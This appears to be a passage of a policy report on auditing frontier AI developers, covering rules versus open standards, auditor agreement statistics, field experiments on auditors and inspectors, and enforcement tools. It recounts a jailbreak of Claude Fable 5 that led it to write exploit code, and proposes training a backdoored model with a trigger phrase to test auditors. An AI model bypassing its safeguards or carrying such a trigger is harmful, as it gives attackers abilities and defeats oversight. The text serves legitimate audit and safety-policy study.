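Lawyers use the word "standard" more narrowly than ISO does. They distinguish a rule, which sets out in advance what the law permits, from a standard, which leaves that decision to whoever judges the act afterwards. A shared standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 can contain both kinds of requirement, so "open standard" is a less ambiguous name for the second kind.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines when each is the better choice. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), gives an example from pollution law. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while an open standard would forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide which ones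 qualify.

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Colin Diver, 1983) illustrates the trade-off between rules that are easy to apply and rules that fit their purpose, using the American rule that airline pilots had to retire at 60. Anyone could apply that rule, but it grounded healthy pilots of 61 and let unfit pilots of 55 keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an unreasonable risk of an accident would fit the purpose perfectly, but pilots could not tell in advance whom it covers. A long table of medical measurements might fit better than the age limit and still give definite answers, but it would be hard to write and use. The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in the Illinois and New York laws resembles the age limit because it is easy to check but only loosely related to danger.

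A rule usually takes more work to write than an open standard, but an open standard takes more work each time somebody has to interpret it. Writing a rule therefore saves more work when a scheme has many licensees. In an invented example, experts need 300 days to settle the meaning of "adequate testing", and their answer saves ten days of argument at every audit. The scheme recovers the 300 days after 30 audits, which takes less than four months if it audits a hundred licensees every year and six years if it audits five. If the definition goes out of date every two years, the scheme with a hundred licensees saves 2,000 days for every 300 spent, while the scheme with five saves only 100.

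For a handful of frontier developers, then, the time saved may not be enough to justify a detailed rule. But developers are also more likely to meet a requirement they can look up. Where a violation could kill thousands of people, better compliance could easily outweigh 300 days of experts' time. Kaplow adds that precise decisions are worth more when they govern future activity, as a licence does, than when they only punish past conduct. Permission to release a model also governs future activity.

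Detail also helps more when licensees differ widely in how much harm they can do, and it need not burden everyone. Most drivers can ignore complicated rules about which roads hazardous cargo may use, while the few who regularly carry it have good reason to learn them. Similarly, a shared AI standard could include a long chapter on biological weapons that a company selling job-interview software would not need to read.

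### Turning a phrase into a pass mark

Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, which is one way to comply with the AI Act, have to decide whether a model's systemic risks are "acceptable" and run evaluations that are at least "state of the art". Companies' own promises contain similar wording. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to give the US government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security.

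An auditor can't check any of these phrases as written. The table shows how an auditor might break them down. The pass marks are illustrative and don't come from the Code or Anthropic.

| Phrase | Questions | Evidence | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" risk | Did the company set its limit before it saw the results? Does the model stay below it? | Dated versions of the framework, test results, minutes of the release decision | The limit predates the final tests, and the whole margin of error lies below it |
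| "State of the art" evaluation | Which methods were available? Did the testers try as hard as a real attacker would? | Testers' logs, time and computing power used, reasons for rejecting other methods | The company used every relevant method published at least six months earlier, or gave a reason that an outside expert accepts |
| "Materially advance the capability frontier" | Compared with which models, and on which tasks? | Scores of the new model and its rivals, dates on which officials got access | Any gain above a margin fixed in advance triggers access at least 30 days before release |

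The Code partly clarifies "acceptable" by telling companies to define measurable levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to leave a safety margin. But auditors can still interpret the same number differently. Suppose a company calls a model acceptable if its success rate on hacking tasks is below 20%, and the model completes 15 tasks out of 100. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 22%. One auditor might pass the model because 15% is below the limit, while another might fail it because the company has not shown that the true rate is. If the model instead completes 60 tasks out of 400, the top of the range falls to 18.5%, and both auditors would pass it. The standard should therefore state how certain the result has to be, as well as the limit.

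"State of the art" is harder to interpret because it depends on what others do. If auditors judge it by competitors' usual practice, the competitors can keep the requirement low by all doing little. Auditors who judge it by published research may demand methods that only two or three laboratories can afford. Developers also know much better than the auditor what a stricter test would cost them, and they have a reason to exaggerate that cost.

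Most of the dispute over "materially advance" would be about which earlier model a new one should be compared with. The wording allows a comparison with either the best model any company has released or the developer's own previous model. A developer that merely catches up with a rival's dangerous model would have to give the government early access only under the second reading.

### Who settles the meaning

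Official guidance is usually the easiest way to settle what a phrase means for many licensees at once, and it can work without changing the text of the law. Kaplow points out that if everyone knows a court will rely on a certain government study of dangerous substances, the effect is almost the same as writing the study's results into a rule. The European Commission could do something similar for AI by publishing examples of evaluations it considers good enough. But guidance covers only the questions its writers anticipated.

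An interpretation request begins with a real case. For example, an auditor asked European Accreditation about the audit time for one-room stores, and the worked calculation in its reply can help other auditors with the same problem. The person who asks chooses which facts to mention, so a useful reply states the facts it relies on. Otherwise a developer could make its testing sound better than it is, get a favourable answer and cite that answer in its defence.

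Published decisions in individual cases can also settle the meaning of a vague term such as "adequate", because each one makes the term a little more like a rule. Confidential certification audits produce few such precedents, and the redactions in Illinois's published reports may remove the facts that another company would need to compare itself with the audited one. A scheme with five developers would also produce only five reports a year.

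Auditors can reduce disagreement before it affects anyone by holding calibration meetings, in which several auditors grade the same file separately, compare their grades and discuss the differences. Competing audit firms may not want to show each other their clients' records, but they could use invented or anonymised files. The auditors should then share their conclusions with the developers, who otherwise have to guess what the auditors agreed.

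Finally, a licensee can appeal. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to have an appeals process that excludes the people who carried out the audit or made the decision. But a licensee has no reason to appeal a lenient interpretation, so appeals will correct auditors who are too strict much more often than those who are too lenient, unless an accreditation body or another outsider can challenge a pass.

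### The accountants' test of suitable criteria

Accountants faced the same problem when clients began to ask for opinions on things other than financial statements, such as environmental reports. Their international standard for this work, ISAE 3000, allows an accountant to accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria have five qualities:

- **Relevant:** they help the report's readers make decisions.
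- **Complete:** they leave out nothing that could change those decisions.
- **Reliable:** different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances.
- **Neutral:** they do not favour one outcome.
- **Understandable:** readers can tell what they mean.

"The system is fair" fails this test. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) suggests checking instead whether a system selects people from different demographic groups at similar rates, within a stated tolerance. Shea Brown works for BABL AI, which audits AI systems.

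ISAE 3000 also distinguishes established criteria, issued by a recognised body, from criteria developed for a single engagement. Accountants can normally presume that established criteria are suitable. Most criteria for AI systems are developed for a single engagement, so the auditor has to justify them each time.

A developer's own safety framework, the main basis for audits in Illinois, would likely fall short on several of the five qualities. The company chooses its own promises, so they may be neither neutral nor complete. Different auditors are also unlikely to reach consistent results on a promise to test "where appropriate".

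The EU's Digital Services Act already applies the accountants' approach to algorithms. It requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation systems. According to Brown, the Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for "reasonable assurance". This is the stronger of the standard's two levels, and it requires the auditor to give a positive opinion. At the weaker level, limited assurance, auditors report only whether they found anything that suggests a serious misstatement.

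Brown reports that the large accounting firms could handle questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its risks, but were much less prepared to judge how the algorithms behaved, because criteria for that hardly existed. Each firm derived some criteria from the law and added its own view of what was enough, so two platforms could face different tests under the same law. BABL AI lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000, so Brown has an interest in calling the framework a success. His account of the missing criteria is easier to accept, because he is conceding a weakness in the audits he defends.

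The accountants' method is also harder to apply to AI models because the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Nobody has settled how many answers an auditor should collect, or how much variation makes a developer's claim materially wrong. The hacking example, where 100 tasks were too few and 400 were enough, suggests that auditors can settle part of this with statistics, but people must still judge how large an error readers should tolerate.

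### When the checklist replaces the purpose

An auditor who must defend a judgement will be tempted to turn a vague requirement into a list of things that are easy to see. For example, the auditor might read "adequate testing" as "the developer has a signed and dated test report". Any two auditors will agree on whether the report exists, so the requirement looks reliable, but it no longer distinguishes a thorough test from a poor one.

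Developers also adapt to the list, for instance by training a model to refuse only the listed questions. China sets numerical pass marks for some AI services, and the usefulness of any such mark depends on the sample of questions used in the test.

More detailed requirements don't always make inspectors agree more. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. The American inspectors had more than 500 detailed federal requirements and the Australians had 31 broad ones, such as respect for residents' privacy, yet the Australian ratings were more consistent. The Braithwaites attributed this partly to the length of the American list. No inspector could check everything, so each concentrated on different items. Australian inspectors also discussed the broad questions with each other, staff and residents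 before deciding.

One remedy is to keep the checklist and add a question that requires judgement, such as whether the evidence as a whole gives good reason to believe that the model is safe to release. Auditors would disagree more about that question. They could record their answers separately to show readers which findings come from the checklist and which from judgement.

### How often inspectors agree

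*Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by Daniel Ho of Stanford, reports a trial with the health department of Seattle and King County. The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to more than four months of peer review, in which pairs visited a food business together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60% of the time. They used these results to identify the most difficult parts of the health code, and worked on training and written guidance at weekly meetings.

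Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had conducted alone. Inspectors in the peer review group detected and scored 17% to 19% more violations, and the differences among inspectors appeared to shrink. Because participation was random, peer review very probably caused the increase. The trial could not establish that every additional finding was correct, because two inspectors can agree on a mistaken reading. The county made peer review a regular practice.

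A figure such as 60% depends partly on the length of the form. If two inspectors agree on each of 50 items 98% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole form in only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of visits. At the same rate, two auditors checking an AI developer against a few hundred requirements would almost never produce identical reports. Whether they agree on the serious findings is more useful to know.

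Agreement on the final verdict can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose two auditors each pass 90% of licensees. If they chose at random, they would still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two auditors agree on 90% of licensees, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A scheme that advertises 90% agreement may therefore be much less consistent than that figure suggests.

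Disagreement between auditors does more harm when developers choose their auditor. Suppose each of three auditors independently has a 70% chance of judging a developer's test inadequate. If the developer is assigned an auditor at random, it has a 30% chance of passing. If it can sound out all three first, the chance that at least one would pass it rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³).

Inspectors' verdicts also depend on when in the working day they inspect. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey for *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). Each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced the violations cited by nearly 4%. If that effect compounds, an inspector would cite about a fifth fewer violations after six hours than at the start. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when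 a visit might keep them at work later than usual.

After inspecting a business with poor or worsening compliance, inspectors also cited more violations at the next, unrelated business. These data are observational, but there is no obvious reason for kitchens to be cleaner when the inspector is more tired.

An audit of an AI developer may last weeks, so the order of visits probably matters less than it would for shorter inspections. The order of work within the audit could still matter, because a team might leave the dense technical records for the end of the day. The team could easily schedule the riskiest material first instead. An auditor who has just audited a careless developer may also be unusually strict with the next one, which is a reason to have a second person grade the findings.

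In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before, if their team had less experience or training, if the team was all male, or if the factory paid for the audit. The companies did not assign auditors at random, so some of these differences may reflect the factories each team visited.

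The result on returning auditors creates a dilemma for AI. Auditors need time to understand a frontier developer's systems, and replacing the whole team every year would lose that knowledge. Replacing some members each year would keep part of it and bring in people with no history at the company, but would require more qualified auditors than a new field is likely to have.

### Claude Fable 5 and the missing requirements

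People who disagree about a written requirement can at least refer to its text, but requirements are not always published. In June 2026, US officials restricted two AI models without publishing what the developer had to do to have the restriction lifted.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

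The letter explained how to apply for a licence and cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials feared use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both reports can be right if the letter named a danger but no specific fault in the models. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern.

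The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. It says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. These results come from the company's own testing, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

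The parties seem to have applied different requirements. If a model must have no jailbreaks at all, Fable 5 failed, but so would every competing model if Anthropic is right that nobody can yet make a model immune. The company argued that such a requirement would stop new releases across the industry. If only jailbreaks that give attackers a new ability are forbidden, Fable 5 passed by Anthropic's evidence. Officials did not publicly choose between the two requirements.

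They also complained about Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which draws on reporting by Axios, says officials also accused it of releasing Fable 5 without explicit approval. A presidential order of 2 June had announced a voluntary system of government testing, and Anthropic did not wait for the new clearinghouse that might have approved the release. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Both sides may believe their own account, because the new system had not yet defined what counted as approval.

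Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, argued that the voluntary system was in practice compulsory licensing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. He accepted that the government's security concerns were legitimate. Ball was about to join OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, as head of strategic futures, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He said the essay did not represent OpenAI's view, but OpenAI also stood to gain from clearer rules because the government had asked it to limit the release of its own GPT-5.6.

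The government relented before it had a safety standard, although Ball had expected it to refuse every general release until then. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say what test the model had passed.

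Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If so, it is unclear how much the filter influenced the decision. Another developer could not tell from the case whether it needs a similar filter, a better relationship with officials or explicit approval before release.

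Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared system for scoring jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the system as having a common playbook for responding. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

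The draft explains what makes a score low or high, but it does not yet say how to combine the four scores or at what total a government should act. The companies that would use it also have an interest in low scores for their own models. Before officials rely on it, several independent teams could score the same 20 jailbreaks separately, as Ho's inspectors did with restaurants, to see whether their scores are similar.

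## Field experiments on auditors and inspections

Having several teams score the same cases can show whether auditors agree, but not whether audits make companies behave better. To test that, researchers have to check some companies in a new way and compare them with others checked in the usual way. If they assign companies at random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The best-known experiments of this kind involved polluting factories, workplaces and taxpayers.

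### Auditors whom the factories did not choose

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when its High Court introduced them to make up for weak government inspections. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

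As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike them off for false reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, usually less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

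*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if factories neither chose nor paid them. The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system for two years.

Under this system the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

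Late in the second year the colleges also rechecked some factories under the ordinary system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported a further 29% as within them. For dust and soot from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Many auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

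The table shows the reform's effects, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Pollution is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings normally vary.

| Outcome | Change under the reform | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | −23 percentage points | −31 to −16 |
| Readings truly within the limit | +3 percentage points | −3 to +8 |
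| Average pollution | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Water pollution only | −0.30 | −0.61 to +0.01 |
| Air pollution only | −0.05 | −0.16 to +0.06 |

False reports of compliance fell by about four fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. The reform therefore did not just attract more honest auditors.

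The evidence on pollution is weaker. The researchers measured it about six months after the last audits, at no more than 236 factories, because they left out those in a separate experiment on inspections. A few very dirty factories under the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

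Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave the worst polluters much more reason than the rest to fear an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10% of the board's actions against factories at up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of its actions against those above ten times the limit.

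Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, based mostly on uncertain figures for pollution damage. They also warned that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Four changes at once

Every factory under the reform got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part made the auditors more honest. It might have been the random assignment, the central pool, the rechecks or the bonus. The fee was also nearly twice what factories usually paid, which may have made auditors more anxious to keep the work.

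Testing every combination of the four parts would take 16 groups. With 473 factories, each group would have about 30, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Some combinations would also make little sense. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

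Reported pollution at the reformed factories fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations (with a standard error of 0.09) when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest than the other changes alone had, although anything else that changed for these factories at the start of the second year could also have caused the rise.

The rechecks may have had their own effect. When the colleges began to recheck factories under the ordinary system, audit firms that had recently been rechecked reported more accurately there. There is no similar evidence for the separate effects of random assignment or the central pool, the two parts that would be hardest to introduce for AI developers.

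### Twice as many inspections

During the same period, the researchers and the board tested whether more visits by government inspectors would reduce pollution. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a random half of 960 factories and required the board to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Before the experiment, the average factory had about 1.2 inspections a year.

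Compliance rose only slightly. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of readings within the limit was 2.5 percentage points higher at factories with extra inspections (95% interval −2 to +7). Average pollution was 0.02 standard deviations lower (interval for the change −0.19 to +0.15). These figures exclude the effect of a reminder letter the researchers sent to some of the factories. The extra inspections may have helped somewhat, but the data rule out a large reduction in pollution.

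The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong factories. When the board's inspectors choose where to go, they visit half of the factories less than once a year and may visit those they expect to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they found fewer extreme violators, and the board seldom punished anyone else. In its records for factories inspected at the ordinary rate, the board took no further action at 83% of the points where it could have. Officials deciding on punishment did not know which factories were in the experiment, and the researchers found no sign that these officials treated reports from the extra inspections differently.

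Punishing a factory also took the board far more work than visiting one. The board inspected one factory in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The factory installed new equipment, but after two more inspections the board ordered it to close again in May. The board let it reopen in June, after another inspection and changes to the production process. An authority that doubles its visits without adding staff for this follow-up may collect more reports without acting on them.

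Duflo and colleagues then fitted a model to the data and estimated that the visits the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how inspectors pick factories and how factories respond, because no group of factories in the experiment received extra visits chosen by the board.

If the estimate is right, a regulator should generally be free to decide whom to inspect, even when it knows fairly little. The board's information about pollution was poor, and the model implies that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. A regulator that visits only the companies it suspects will never learn what violations it is missing at the others. Choosing a small share of visits at random would reveal some of these violations and make it harder for a well-connected company to avoid inspection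 altogether.

### Random safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency inspects some employers at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They looked at changes in injuries and costs over time, so lasting differences between the groups should not affect the result.

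Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The cost figure is probably less certain, since one very serious injury can cost more than dozens of minor ones. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, but with only about 800 workplaces, they could easily have missed a small loss of jobs.

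Levine also told the committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That claim extends well beyond the study's sample, which consisted of single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary (2012). A company with many plants might respond less to an inspection at one of them, or it might apply the lessons at all of them.

The study does not show why injuries fell. A safety inspector can fine an employer, but can also point out a hazard the employer had not noticed. If most of the benefit came from such advice, ISO's ban on auditors recommending solutions may make audits less effective.

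### Tax audits and warning letters in Denmark

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority to test the effects of audits and audit threats separately on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers from both groups. It told some recipients that they would certainly be audited and others that the probability was one half.

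The researchers found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and letters both led people to declare significantly more of this income, and the letter saying an audit was certain had the stronger effect. Neither changed the income reported by employers and banks, where there was little evasion to deter.

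The letters worked before any auditor had looked at the new tax returns, so advice from an inspector cannot explain their effect. But the announced audit probabilities were far higher than most taxpayers normally face, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice an increase from, say, 1% to 2%. The researchers' measure of evasion also depends on what auditors can find, and even a thorough audit may miss cash payments.

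The reminder letters in Gujarat told factories to meet the emission limits but did not announce an inspection, and they had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. Factories and taxpayers differ in many ways, but it makes sense that people respond more to news about their chances of being caught than to a reminder of the law.

### When more inspection changes conduct

The Californian and Danish results suggest that inspection improves conduct, while the extra inspections in Gujarat achieved very little. The researchers made different comparisons, which helps reconcile these results. In California, they compared workplaces with and without a random inspection. The Danish letters raised the chance of an audit to 50% or 100%. In Gujarat, the extra visits were added to an average of more than one a year, and the board took no action against most moderate violators.

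Under the deterrence condition, doubling the inspection probability doubles the expected penalty. For a factory slightly above the limit, the expected penalty was still close to zero after doubling, because the board would probably ignore the report from a second visit.

Duflo and colleagues' audit experiment also supports this reading. It added no audits, yet pollution fell at the factories that stood to lose the most from an accurate report. More accurate reports can therefore reduce pollution where more frequent visits cannot, as long as someone acts on them.

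Other explanations are possible. Preventing an injury may cost less than cleaning waste water. Californian employers also save on compensation when they prevent injuries, while a factory gains little from a cleaner river. Four experiments in three countries are not enough to show which differences matter most.

For Illinois, this suggests that auditing large frontier developers twice a year instead of once would probably achieve little by itself. Making the audit more accurate, or giving the Attorney General more staff to act on the reports, is likely to do more. The Gujarat board could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and better reports might have changed nothing if it could only have imposed small fines.

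### Whether it matters who pays the auditor

Only the audit experiment in Gujarat changed who paid the auditor, and it changed other things at the same time. Other evidence also suggests that who pays affects the results, but it isn't conclusive. Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors of supply-chain factories reported fewer violations when the factory paid, but who paid was not randomly assigned. Duflo and colleagues cite Günter Strobl and Han Xia's comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

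In the Danish experiment, which did not involve private auditors, taxpayers were honest about income that someone else had already reported. An employee can hardly shop around for an employer who will understate wages to the tax authority, but a factory in Gujarat could easily look for an auditor who would understate its pollution.

This suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. If a developer paid a fixed fee but a regulator chose the auditor, the auditor would have little to gain from pleasing the developer. If a common fund paid but the developer chose, lenient auditors would still get more work. This argument rests on incentives, since the experiments have not tested either arrangement alone.

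Gujarat also shows that formal safeguards can achieve little by themselves. Its rules on auditor qualifications, rotation and decertification were stricter in some respects than Illinois's rules for AI auditors, which never require a developer to change auditors. But almost nobody checked the Gujarat auditors' work, so the threat of decertification probably worried few of them.

Randomly assigned auditors can keep the same client for more than a year, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. Random assignment also requires a large enough pool of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three firms were qualified to audit a frontier developer and one of them had recently advised it, only two would be left to draw from.

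### What would be different with AI developers

There are too few frontier developers to repeat these experiments on them. Suppose a regulator assigned auditors at random to two of five developers, and those two then had the best safety records. There are ten ways to choose two developers out of five, so luck alone would produce this result one time in ten, and more careful measurement would not lower that chance.

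Including smaller AI companies would help only partly. The pollution estimate in the audit experiment came from up to 236 factories, and its confidence interval almost reached zero. With a tenth as many companies and equally variable readings, the standard error would be about three times as large, or 0.31, and a reduction of 0.21 could not be distinguished from chance.

A regulator could get more data by randomising within each company. For instance, it could take 60 safety claims from each of five developers, let the developer choose the auditors for half of them, and assign auditors at random to the rest. Comparing these 300 claims could show whether assigned auditors find more faults. The experiment would be much less informative about the developers' own conduct, because a company that expects strict auditors for half of its claims will probably prepare all of them more carefully.

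The greater difficulty is that the Gujarat researchers could compare the auditors' reports with something close to the truth, because the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. Some claims about AI models allow a similar check. A second team can run the same test on the same model with the same settings and check whether the scores agree within the margin of error. It can also read the logs to confirm that the developer ran the test on the date it gave.

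Nobody can directly measure whether testing was good enough to reveal a dangerous ability. If two teams both fail to get a model to help with a cyberattack, the model may be incapable of it, or neither team may have found the right approach.

This also makes copying the accuracy bonus risky. In Gujarat, the surest way for an auditor to match the college's reading was to measure the pollution properly. An AI auditor paid for agreeing with a second team might earn more by guessing that team's findings, and would lose money by reporting an unusual fault that the team was likely to miss.

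One way around this is to create cases where the truth is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this by training a model to give forbidden help whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and asking several audit teams to examine it. If 12 out of 20 teams found the fault, the estimated probability of detecting faults of that kind would be about 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 36% to 81%. Such a trial could also compare auditors working under different pay arrangements without involving real developers. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and the regulator can plant only faults of a kind somebody has already imagined.

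## Enforcement tools and the evidence of their effect

In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the factories that risked closure. An auditor's finding may change very little if the licensee loses nothing by ignoring it. The auditor can only ask for a correction, while a certification body can withdraw a certificate and a government can sometimes take a model off the market.

### From a request to a ban

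The table lists the tools from mild to severe, but the order is approximate because bad publicity can cost a company more than a small fine.

| Tool | Who can use it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Request for corrective action | Auditor or certification body | At the end of the audit, with a deadline for the reply |
| Follow-up audit | Certification body | At short notice if necessary |
| Reduced scope | Certification body | Once part of the system has persistently or seriously failed |
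| Suspension of the certificate | Certification body | On the day of the decision, usually for six months at most |
| Withdrawal of the certificate | Certification body | When a suspended licensee misses its deadline |
| Information order | European Commission, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Weeks |
| Publicity | Any public authority | The same day |
| Fine | European Commission, American courts | Months or years |
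| Market restriction | European Commission, American courts, US Commerce Department | Hours in one case, but longer where the company has a right to reply first |
| Revocation of permission to operate | The authority that gave the permission | Usually after a hearing |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to suspend a certificate when the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, when the licensee refuses a surveillance or recertification audit, or when the licensee asks for a suspension. The certificate is then temporarily invalid, and the licensee must stop advertising it. If the licensee solves the problem in time, it gets the certificate back. Otherwise the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

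The six-month suspension period comes from a note in the standard about what happens in most cases, so it is a guide and not a strict limit. A frontier developer could release several models in that time, because releasing them never required the certificate. A suspension hurts the developer only if customers insist on a valid certificate. A bank might cancel a contract, but most chatbot users will never hear of the suspension.

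Reducing a certificate's scope removes the failing part from it. For example, a company certified for both its chatbot and its hiring software could lose certification for the hiring software. This is proportionate, but the company can still say it is certified, and customers have to read the scope to find out what is missing.

Public authorities can impose sanctions even on companies that do not value certificates. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider under the AI Act before requesting information. The request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

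Revocation hardly exists for frontier developers, because they mostly do not need a licence. Illinois comes closest, but it mainly requires developers to file a disclosure statement.

An accreditation body can also act against an auditor by reducing, suspending or withdrawing its accreditation, which affects all of the auditor's clients. Under IAF's rules on transferring certificates, clients of an auditor that has lost its accreditation must finish moving to another within six months, or before their certificates expire if that is sooner. With only two or three competent auditors in the field, the others might not have time to take on the extra clients. The accreditation body could instead observe more of the auditor's work, or bar it from the most demanding audits until it hires better staff.

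### The enforcement pyramid

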